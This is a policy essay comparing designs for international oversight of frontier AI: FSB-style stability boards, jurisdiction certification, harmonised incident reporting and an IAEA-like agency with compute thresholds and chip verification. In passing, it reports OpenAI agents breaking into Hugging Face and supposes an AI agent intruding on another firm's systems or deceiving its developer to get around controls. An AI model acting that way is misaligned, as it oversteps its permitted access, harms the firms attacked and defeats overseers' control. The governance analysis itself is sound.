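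Komaitis wants AI safety institutes and other evaluators to form a comparable network. They would test models, investigate incidents and challenge companies' claims, using common methods so that others could compare and repeat their work. A researcher in Nairobi might spot a problem with a local language or public service that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. Accreditation would show which institutions could safely handle advanced systems. Governments would still set the rules, and companies would provide access and technical information.

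The main objection is that AI development is far more concentrated than the internet, as Komaitis himself accepts. A few companies control much of the computing power, money and expertise, and access to the most advanced models. Network owners hit by the Morris worm could examine and repair their own computers, but an evaluator in Nairobi needs the developer's permission to examine a closed American model and cannot repair it. Evaluators could work more freely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

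Frontier AI development is concentrated in a few companies, which also weakens the comparison with internet standards. Thousands of networks need to connect with each other, so each has a reason to follow common rules. A leading AI developer can refuse to cooperate with a foreign evaluator and still sell its products. But having so few companies to regulate should make a legal duty easier for a government to enforce, if the companies are within its jurisdiction.

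Komaitis's argument about expertise is persuasive. A central body that relied on companies for its evidence would be a weak regulator, and evaluators in many countries could catch one another's mistakes. But his network would still need laws that give evaluators access to closed models, and the governments best placed to pass them are in the countries where the developers are based.

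## A stability board for digital technologies and AI

Komaitis would leave rule-making to governments, but national rules still have to fit together. A stability board, a body for digital technologies or AI modelled on the Financial Stability Board, could try to coordinate those rules without a treaty. Robert Fay proposed such a board in 2019, and Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman proposed another in 2023, but neither exists.

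### The Digital Stability Board

Fay held senior posts at the Bank of Canada before joining the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. He first suggested a Digital Stability Board in an essay for a CIGI collection by Owen, Docquir and colleagues, *Models for Platform Governance*. Fay and Medhora (2021) set out the proposal most fully in a brief for the G20, *A Global Governance Framework for Digital Technologies*.

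Fay and Medhora compared social media companies with the banks of the 1990s and 2000s. Governments had regulated the banks lightly, trusting self-interest and reputation to restrain them. The Financial Stability Forum was supposed to watch for danger, but Fay and Medhora called it a "talk shop" whose advice no country had to follow. They wanted the G20 to act again, as it had when it turned the Forum into the Financial Stability Board (FSB) after the crash. They argued that platforms had grown as large and opaque as the banks, and that no existing institution covered all the problems platforms caused.

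The new board would have five tasks:

1. Coordinate standards, regulations and policies on data and AI. The subjects would range from privacy and the accountability of algorithms to misinformation, competition and fair elections.
2. Monitor whether governments carry these out, and review the platforms too.
3. Assess risks in the digital economy, using the platforms' own data and algorithms.
4. Try out new kinds of regulation, for example in "sandboxes", where firms test a product under a regulator's supervision.
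5. Pass its findings to other organisations and help countries with little expertise of their own.

A Plenary would meet at least once a year to set objectives. Working groups of regulators, standard-setters, campaigners and platforms would report to the Plenary, which would report to the G20. Fay and Medhora suggested starting with a working group on technical standards, since many organisations were already writing standards without coordination.

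Fay wanted a much wider membership than the FSB's, and argued in *Global tech could be regulated like global banks*, an article for The Irish Times, that the process should be open to every country and organisation that wished to join. In slides presented at the UN's trade and development body, CIGI promised developing countries an explicit role. It also proposed starting with a "coalition of the willing", namely the International Grand Committee, a group of parliamentarians from several countries who had been questioning technology companies.

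The board proposed by Fay and Medhora differs from the FSB more than they acknowledge. They credit the FSB's success partly to forums that include civil society, but neither companies nor campaign groups can join the FSB, and its public consultations attract few responses. Their board would be a cross between the FSB and the Internet Governance Forum. Platforms, campaigners and governments would probably find it much harder to reach consensus than central bankers do.

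The third task has a different problem, because a digital board would depend on its members first obtaining legal powers to inspect algorithms. Fay and Medhora argue that giving regulators access to algorithms is no different in principle from what happens in finance. In finance, though, the right to see banks' books belongs to national supervisors, under national law, and the FSB relies on what they pass on.

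Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, and Bruno Liebhaberg supported the idea in a report for a Brussels think tank, recommending that the G20 create the board (Lamy and Liebhaberg, *Global Governance for the Digital Ecosystems*). The G20 did not do so. Mark Carney's 2026 proposal for a "technology stability" body comes closest to reviving the idea.

### The Geotechnology Stability Board

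Bremmer founded the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Their August 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs* called for three separate arrangements to govern AI. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) summarises them as a scientific panel modelled on the IPCC, a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the FSB, and an arms-control arrangement between the United States, China and their largest technology companies.

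The board would aim to protect "geopolitical stability" from rapid changes caused by AI. Officials and experts would look for weaknesses, coordinate action to reduce them and respond when something went wrong. They would work closely with large technology companies, which Eurasia Group compares to the banks whose failure could bring down the financial system. The reasoning is that AI will almost certainly spread, so hostile groups will get hold of it and governments need a way to react together.

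The plan is much vaguer than Fay's about how the board would make standards or check compliance. It also gives the board the job of responding to emergencies, which the FSB does not really do. When a bank is collapsing, central banks lend it money and national authorities take it over. The FSB helps them prepare and share lessons afterwards. An AI board would need national bodies that could act within hours of an attack. In most countries these would be the cybersecurity agencies, which the plan does not mention.

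The FSB already does some monitoring of the financial risks from AI. In April 2026 it began collecting its members' information on Anthropic's Mythos model so that regulators could judge the risk of autonomous cyberattacks, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Tiff Macklem, who chairs the committee responsible, said officials had "work to do" in comparing this danger with others, such as private credit.

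The scientific panel is the only one of the three arrangements with a close equivalent in practice, the UN's panel on AI, which began work in 2026. No government has set up the stability board.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

A standard with no penalty behind it is easy to ignore. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, tried to solve this problem with trade. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, meaning countries or other territories with their own laws, rather than individual companies or models. The scheme would work as follows:

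1. The organisation and national regulators agree on minimum safety standards.
2. The organisation examines whether a country has put the standards into law and can enforce them.
3. Certified countries refuse to import products if any AI in the supply chain comes from an uncertified country.
4. They may also refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.

Suppose a German hospital wants to buy a scanner made in Japan. Both countries are certified, but the scanner's software uses an AI model trained in an uncertified country. Germany would block the sale. The Japanese manufacturer would look for another AI model, and the uncertified country would lose business until it improved its laws.

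Aviation already works rather like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and the US aviation regulator checks whether other countries enforce them. If a country does not, the regulator can bar its airlines from the United States. Trager and colleagues also borrow from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose grey list imposes economic costs on countries with weak controls against money laundering.

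One proposal would base standards on licences for models, the firms that train them and large data centres. A model would need a licence if its training took more than about 10²⁴ calculations, a figure that regulators would adjust as methods improved. National regulators would inspect the companies, so that foreign inspectors could not take trade secrets. A small country without the staff to do this could ask the international organisation to monitor its firms.

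An optional rule would require a country to enforce the trade limits to keep its own certificate. Governments usually hesitate to punish an offender because each would rather leave it to the others. Under this rule, punishment would be automatic, and governments would have to cooperate to prevent it.

Trager and his co-authors concede that software is harder to control than physical goods, and that the stricter version could collapse if a few large markets left. The second weakness looks more serious, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. If the United States declined to seek certification, Germany and Japan would have to give up American AI or leave the scheme, and they would probably leave. The scheme would therefore need at least one of the two largest producers from the start.

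The proposal called for a global summit to agree on milestones and for the new organisation's structure to be settled within six months. Britain held such a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but governments there chose to test models and commission a scientific report. No international organisation certifies countries for AI. Parts of the scheme exist separately, since the United States restricts exports of advanced chips and the EU makes compliance with its AI Act a condition of selling in its market. But the United States bases its chip controls mainly on rivalry with China, and a country cannot escape them by adopting better safety laws.

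### What the FSB could rely on

Some of what the FSB needed already existed when it was founded. The table lists five conditions that helped the FSB and compares each with the current situation in AI.

| Condition | Finance in 2009 | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National regulators with legal powers | Bank supervisors in every member country | The EU, some US states and a few countries; elsewhere mostly institutes that test models by agreement |
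| Specialist standard-setters | The Basel Committee and its counterparts, whose members are regulators | Technical bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where company engineers write much of the text |
| Shared measures of risk | Capital ratios and risk-weighted assets | The amount of computing used in training |
| A political patron | G20 leaders during a crisis | Supportive governments, mostly without leading developers |
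| A reason to keep rules level | Banks compete across borders and their failures spread | Developers compete too, and want fewer conflicting rules |

AI has many standards but no equivalent of the Basel Committee. Many of the central bankers who agree on a capital ratio there can impose it in their own countries, but the engineers who help to write ISO standards have no such power. In 2023 ISO published a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Companies can pay an auditor to certify that they follow it, but no government has to require this.

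The lack of a common measure may be the hardest gap to fill. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, while California's threshold for a frontier model is ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Even if governments agreed on one number, it would measure the computation used to train a model rather than the danger it poses. A smaller model with better training methods can be more capable than a larger, older one.

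Tests of what models can do would be a better measure, but they quickly become outdated. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations) that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models reach the top of the scale on existing tests, evaluators often leave out how uncertain their results are, and a certificate issued in March may not describe the system customers use in June. Bank supervisors also disagreed, but they could all calculate the same ratio.

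Political support for such a board is growing among governments that host few leading AI developers. Britain plans to take AI standards to the G20 in 2027, which could give a board the G20 backing that the FSB had, if the United States and China agreed.

Governments also have less reason to regulate AI strictly on their own than they had with banks. When a bank fails, the taxpayers of its home country usually pay, so its government has a selfish motive for strict rules, but an AI system can do most of its damage abroad. Pressure from companies, which would prefer one reporting form to a dozen, may push governments towards common rules. That pressure will help most with standardising paperwork, and much less with agreeing on rules that delay a profitable model.

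### How much of the national tier exists

Of the existing bodies, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science looks most like the beginnings of a stability board. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Their specialists have tested models together, including in several languages and on tasks that AI agents carry out, to learn why different teams get different results from the same test.

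This work could eventually supply the missing common measure. But most members are represented by research institutes, which rely on a company's permission to examine its model. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, a regulator within the European Commission.

#### The European Union

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. It can also demand documents and evaluate models itself. In November 2025 it proposed to strengthen the AI Office's role in supervision and enforcement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission proposed centralised oversight of AI systems by AI Office*. As a member of a stability board, the EU could promise to implement a standard and would have a regulator to do so.

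Few other governments could say the same. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, but with a grace period of at least a year before any fines. Japan's 2025 law has no penalties for companies. Andrew Bailey warned in an August letter to the G20 that many jurisdictions have no effective procedures for the release of frontier models, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*.

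#### American states

In the United States, the binding rules for frontier developers come from the states. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law.

The penalties are much smaller than the EU's. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion could face an EU fine of up to $1.5 billion, but no more than $1 million for a first violation in New York. Still, the authorities exist and have rules to enforce. New York has put its new AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, so some of its officials will know how international standards become national rules.

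#### The federal debate

A stability board would expect the federal government to take the American seat, but the government has not decided what kind of regulator it wants. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before a wider release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

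Another idea was to copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Thomas (2026) writes on the legal website Lawfare that he proposed an AI version in April, that Google adopted the structure in June, and that in July Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he wanted such a body working before the end of the year.

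Under the Hassabis plan, independent experts would test models for dangerous abilities in the month before release. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but testing would later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The White House was considering a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supported. A draft order to create the body circulated inside the administration and then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

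Some critics doubted that such a body would stay private or survive in court. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, pointed out that the SEC had gradually taken control of FINRA's rules and decisions. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, raised constitutional objections. Those objections have some basis, because in 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC reviewed the decision. An AI regulator that could keep a company's main product off the market would face the same challenge.

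Congress was considering firmer rules. In July Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create a national framework for developing and deploying advanced AI (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill grew out of a broader draft that *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, compares with the state laws. By mid-September House committees had approved eleven AI bills, one of which would require incident reports and outside audits, but the full House had not voted on any of them (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

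Senate negotiators wanted a law that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Such a law could give the United States a stronger regulator than the EU has. But if Congress weakened the federal powers during negotiations and kept the override, the country would lose the state rules and get little in return.

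### A worked example: reporting serious incidents

A common rule for reporting AI incidents would be a sensible first project, because several governments already have their own rules. The table compares three of them. The EU's deadlines come from its voluntary 2025 code of practice. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which itself requires only that they report incidents "without undue delay".

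| | California | New York (from January 2027) | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Special cases | 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | None as short as California's | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death |
| Who receives the report | The state's emergency services office | The AI office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |

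Suppose a developer that sells in New York, the EU and California learns at 9am on Monday 1 March 2027 that one of its AI agents has broken into another company's computers and copied files, without anyone being hurt. If the incident must be reported in all three places, the developer has to tell New York by 9am on Thursday, the EU by Saturday and California by Tuesday 16 March.

The same break-in could require a report in the EU but not in the United States. Under California's law, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. The developer must also report an agent that deceives it to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York largely follows California's terms. The EU's code covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if no one is injured, although a developer might argue that the rules do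 not apply to a model it has not yet released. If a board harmonised only the reporting deadlines, it would leave the definitions of an incident, which differ more, unchanged.

#### What the board could settle

The board's risk committee would notice the mismatch and ask a working group, ideally made up of the officials who receive the reports, to draft a standard. American states have no seats at the FSB, but state insurance regulators take part in the international body that sets insurance standards. A board could include California and New York in the same way.

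The group might propose a short first notice within 72 hours and a full report within 15 days. It would have to define an incident, specify when the two time limits begin and list the facts that every report should contain. It could also decide whether near misses count as incidents. After a public consultation, the members would adopt the text by consensus.

If the standard were a minimum, the EU could keep its two-day deadline for critical infrastructure. New York could keep its deadline but might have to widen its definition. California would have to add an early notice and probably widen its definition too. The board could settle these terms in writing within a year or two, since the FSB took one year to finalize its draft standard on loss-absorbing capacity, which was much more expensive.

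The FSB has tried something similar for cyber incidents at financial firms. In 2023 it concluded that a single set of reporting rules for every country was not feasible and recommended ways to bring national rules closer together. In April 2025 it published a common reporting format, known as FIRE, which authorities may adopt in whole or in part. This suggests that an AI board would agree on a common format for reports before it agreed on a deadline for submitting them.

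#### What it could only request

The board could not change any deadline. California's legislature would have to amend its law, and a federal negotiator could not promise that it would. The state's law allows its emergency services office to accept reports under an equivalent federal rule instead, so no amendment would be needed if such a rule existed.

The board could ask members to share the reports they receive, but secrecy laws might prevent them from doing so. FSB members faced the same obstacle with crypto-assets. The board also could not check whether a company had reported honestly. If a developer did not report a break-in, only a national authority with the power to demand records could prove it.

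Peer reviewers could later compare how many incident reports each member had received and how quickly. The anonymous summary of incidents that California must publish every year from 2027 would help. A country with several large developers and no reports would need to explain why it had none. Judging by the crypto review, many members would still lack final rules two years later.

#### Where a non-member escapes

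A developer in a non-member country would still have to report if it sold its model in the market of a member whose law covered foreign sellers, as the EU's does. Losing access to the European market would cost a large company far more than reporting.

The rule would have little effect on a company that sold only at home or used its most capable model internally. It would have even less effect on an open-weight model from a non-member country, whose developer may have no office, customers or bank account within a member's reach. If criminals used such a model to attack a Canadian hospital, Canada would know about the attack but might learn nothing about the model.

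Members could respond with the trade limits that Trager and his co-authors propose. Refusing all AI products from a country because it has no reporting law seems excessive, and a government would struggle to justify it to its businesses. A ban would be easier to justify if a country let its developers skip safety testing altogether, but it would not remove copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

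### Objections

#### Governments do not want the same things

Finance ministers disagree about a great deal, but they all want to prevent a banking collapse. Governments have no such common goal in digital policy. Fay and Medhora include misinformation and fair elections in their board's mandate, but governments disagree about which measures on these subjects protect the public and which are censorship, so a standard on misinformation that both China and the United States could accept would be useless.

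Fay and Medhora answer that countries could vary the rules to suit their values. That works for the details, but members who could vary every rule would not have agreed on anything. It would be better to give the board a shorter list of subjects, starting with incident reports, the security of models and tests of whether models can help people make biological weapons. Even governments with very different politics want to keep AI agents from breaking into their computers.

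Poorer countries might see little benefit for themselves in a board with a short list, because governments at the UN's dialogue in July ranked help with developing and using AI above safety. Similarly, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue that the public would not trust the proposed American regulator if it tested only for what companies and security agencies feared and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. The board could offer poorer countries access to its experts and test results, but it could not settle arguments about jobs or privacy and should not claim to.

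#### The FSB needed a crisis

The G20 strengthened the FSB's predecessor only after the banking system had nearly collapsed. Fay and Medhora hoped that the pandemic would have the same effect on digital policy, but it did not. After the Hugging Face break-in, governments responded with calls for action and a voluntary declaration. If governments will create a stability board only after a disaster on the scale of 2008, it will come too late to protect the people harmed by that disaster.

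The history also supports a more hopeful reading. The Financial Stability Forum had met for ten years without preventing the crash, but leaders could expand it within months because its officials already knew each other and had a secretariat. The network of AI institutes could likewise give governments something to build on if an accident made them willing to do more. Its members could agree now, without a new institution, on a common form for reporting incidents and on how to warn each other.

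#### Companies may capture the officials

Officials who depend on a few companies for information, and perhaps for their next job, may come to see things as the companies do. Both proposed stability boards would work closely with the companies. Fay and Medhora would put platforms in the working groups, and Bremmer and Suleyman treat large technology firms as partners in keeping order. Suleyman was running an AI company when he and Bremmer wrote their proposal.

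A board could follow the FSB and admit only public authorities as members, with companies speaking when invited. This would keep companies out of the decisions, but officials would depend just as much on their knowledge. A legal right of access to AI models would reduce that dependence more than a membership rule would.

How the body is funded also matters. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the firms whose bonds they rated and gave high ratings to many bonds that failed in 2008. The article proposes letting companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for the work of defining "safe". FINRA tries to limit industry influence by having more public governors than industry governors on its board, although public governors can acquire conflicts of interest too.

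The American debate shows how companies could gain influence over a stability board that formally excluded them. If the United States created an industry-funded regulator and chose it as the country's representative on the board, the leading developers would be paying for one of the most important seats. According to the same article, officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would probably be reluctant to accept such a body as the judge of international standards. The other members could insist that a government department take the seat, but its officials might still have to rely on the industry-funded regulator for evidence.

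## An inspection agency for AI

Members of a stability board would have to rely on what companies and other governments told them. An AI inspection agency modeled on the IAEA would send its own inspectors to check. Governments would first have to agree on what the inspectors may see, and the inspectors would need something they can measure.

### From a blog post to the Call

*Governance of superintelligence*, a short blog post published by three OpenAI founders in May 2023, called for an "IAEA" for superintelligence. It proposed that any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as computing power, should come under an international authority. The authority would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they released their models. The post did not explain which states would have to join or why they would let inspectors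 in.

António Guterres said the following month that he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. Belfield (2024) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that others, including the Pope, took up the idea, but that nobody made a substantive proposal at the time. In September 2024, an advisory body appointed by Guterres decided not to recommend an agency yet.

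Governments returned to the idea in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had admitted losing control of what they made, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). On 21 September, during the UN General Assembly, he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

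The Call makes three demands. Companies should accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international body "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

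This wording does not commit anyone to creating an IAEA for AI. It does not mention inspectors, a right of entry or penalties, and an institution could "enable" verification just by publishing test methods for others to use. The thresholds concern what a model can do rather than how much computing went into it, so someone would have to judge when a model had crossed one.

Leaders from 20 countries, including Germany, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, signed at the launch, along with Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. Mark Carney, a former FSB chair who has proposed his own "technology stability" body, signed for Canada, so he evidently sees room for both models. By 25 September, 26 countries had signed, including France but not the United States, China, Britain, Italy or Poland, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay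 Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). By 20 November the total was 32, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

The signatories can set conditions for companies that sell in their markets, but they cannot send inspectors into a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia.

### What Guterres asked for in Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026 Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked member states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what it would include:

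- safety measures that countries share
- similar methods for testing models
- clear standards and safeguards
- minimum rules on transparency
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- help for every country to put these into practice

According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), Guterres wanted governments to develop the framework within a year and called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

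This is much less than the agency Guterres supported in 2023. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said beforehand, according to Global Issues. Countries would use the framework to build their own safety institutions. Independent oversight could develop into inspection, but the summit did not settle who would carry it out. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the request.

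One reason for starting small is that many governments could do little with an inspector's findings. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. The summit's final text called for more investment in poorer countries' AI capacity, and participants proposed that countries share regional pools of processors.

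Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, also wanted a power that would not depend on any agency. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, she said the switch should be a condition of the sale. With one, a small state could protect itself from a service it had bought, but not from an attacker abroad using the same model.

### Two detailed designs

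#### Four linked institutions

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes four institutions that would support one another:

1. **National rules.** A developer tells its government before starting a training run above a threshold, initially 10²⁶ calculations. Later it may need permission. It also protects the model from theft, reports how its data centres are used and submits the model for testing before release.
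2. **An International AI Agency.** The agency brings national rules into line, monitors compliance and helps countries benefit from AI.
3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Members do not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a state unless the agency finds that it complies. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts nuclear exports in a similar way.
4. **A joint project.** The United States, its allies and companies carry out the largest training runs together.

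Belfield expects the agency to take years or decades to develop. National institutes would first test models and share their methods, and governments would then agree on safeguards at AI summits. Monitoring would begin with simple checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. Inspectors would enter data centres only in the last stage, and might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring features.

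Belfield's plan relied partly on an American executive order that required developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

#### A conditional treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a single conditional treaty, under which developers could continue above a threshold unless auditors found an unacceptable risk. National AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold. The institutes or other public bodies would examine each model periodically during development, with partial or full access to its inner workings. Full access includes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security and management.

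If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones.

| | IAEA | Belfield | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Nuclear material in peaceful use | A training run above 10²⁶ calculations | A training run above a threshold set by safety institutes |
| What inspectors examine | Material, plants and records | Chips and data centres; national institutes test the models | Models, security and management, as well as chips and data centres |
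| Access | Agreed points on routine visits; more under the Additional Protocol | Remote monitoring, later visits to sampled chips | Partial or full access to models; site inspections, possibly by an international body |
| Response to a breach | The Board reports the state to the UN Security Council | The government stops the run; other states withhold chips | Governments enforce the rules and pause development |
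| Who has to take part | Almost every state | The United States and a few chip-producing allies | The United States and China, at least |

Each plan would be hard to enforce against the United States. Under the treaty, an American government would have to stop an American company, perhaps while a Chinese competitor was catching up. Belfield's chip ban is a real penalty, but American companies design most of the chips, so it could not be used against the United States. The IAEA has a similar weakness, because the Security Council's permanent members can veto sanctions on themselves.

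### How far the nuclear comparison holds

#### Material and software

The IAEA can detect missing plutonium because removing it from a store leaves less than the accounts record. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so the accounts would still balance. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could check how well a company guarded that file, but could never be sure that only one copy existed.

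Chips are much more like nuclear material than computing power or training methods are, because they are made in factories, each one has a location and inspectors can count them. Computing power is more like electricity, because it has to be metered during use. Training methods and code resemble scientific knowledge, which the IAEA never tried to control.

Belfield answers the complaint that AI is intangible by comparing training to uranium enrichment. The product may be software, but making it takes huge and expensive equipment, so governments should watch the process. This is a good argument for inspecting data centres before and during training, but it helps little afterwards, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it.

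A more basic difference is that most countries in the NPT promised not to build nuclear weapons, and inspectors check whether they keep that promise, but no comparable ban exists for AI. States would first have to accept a rule for an AI agency to check, such as one requiring an audit for any training run above a certain size.

#### A few large sites or many small ones

A rough calculation shows why defenders of an agency think it could find a large training run. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. A run of 10²⁶ calculations would keep about 29,000 of these chips busy for 100 days. With cooling, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. A site like that is hard to hide from satellites or the electricity company.

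Inspectors would not have to check every chip. If a country had a million registered chips and secretly moved 29,000 of them, inspectors who checked 104 chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, according to the IAEA's sampling formula. Belfield also argues that random audits would probably be enough, because a frontier data centre needs so many chips.

The supply chain is also unusually narrow. Each item on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A register could start with reports from six firms: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. It could exclude almost all other computing, because the most advanced AI chips are only about one in 400,000 of all chips.

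The register would need those companies to help, either voluntarily or because a law compels them. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want AI development to continue at full speed, while executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose limits on who can buy its chips.

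#### A threshold that loses its meaning

The IAEA can keep using 8 kg of plutonium as its significant quantity because the physics does not change. A computing threshold for AI training becomes outdated as developers find more efficient methods. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

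If the computation needed to train a given model halves every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take 10²⁴ in about four and a half years. 290 chips, which would fit in one room, could do that many calculations in 100 days. To detect that 290 chips were missing from a million, inspectors would have to check more than 10,000.

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training calculations would have covered the original GPT-4 but missed a later model that beat it on most tests. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, on Belfield's figures. The later model, V3, was released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024 and took about a sixth as many. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips for roughly two months.

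Lowering the threshold can bring weak models under the rules. Scholefield and colleagues found treaty proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, so the highest was ten thousand times the lowest. The lowest would have covered GPT-2, a weak text generator from 2019. They note that experts disagree about whether to count the computing a model uses after training, which can improve its answers considerably.

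Supporters reply that regulators can revise the number, and some want them to do so every couple of months. They can also argue that new dangers tend to appear first in the largest models, so watching the biggest sites would warn governments before the same abilities became cheap to develop. That warning would be valuable, but an agency that watched only big sites could delay the spread of those abilities only briefly. Belfield accepts that his plan would be much less compelling if better methods, or training spread over many sites, made large data centres unnecessary.

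#### Companies and states

Private companies build most frontier AI, but private ownership does not by itself rule out international inspection. The IAEA already inspects privately owned nuclear plants. The government signs the agreement and makes the operator comply. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects private chemical factories in the same way.

Companies can still influence what governments sign. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets, as Belfield recounts. AI developers have more reason to worry, since an inspector with full access to a model could steal a product worth billions by copying one file. Checking only the chips avoids this risk, but it reveals much less about whether the model is dangerous.

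#### Slow institutions and fast technology

Comprehensive nuclear safeguards arrived fourteen years after the IAEA was founded. At that pace, an AI agency's first full rules would cover technology that was already several generations old. Letting technical institutes change the threshold would save time, but governments would have to accept limits they had not negotiated.

Rapid improvement in chips gives an AI agency an advantage that the IAEA lacks. New chips soon outperform stockpiled ones, so a country under an export ban would start to fall behind within a few years. New monitoring features would also spread as data centres replaced their equipment.

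### What inspectors could verify today

Scholefield and colleagues sort verification methods into four groups, from least to most feasible: monitoring features built into chips, on-site inspections, remote sensing such as satellite images, and customs and financial records. Intelligence services already use the two most feasible methods, so governments could begin to watch each other's data centres without a new agency. In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly checked compliance with arms-control agreements mainly by satellite.

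Checking a chip's location may soon be practical. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the question and reply take four milliseconds in total, the chip can be no more than 400 km away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may be busy. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that could help its customers locate their chips, but using it was optional, and smugglers are unlikely to use it.

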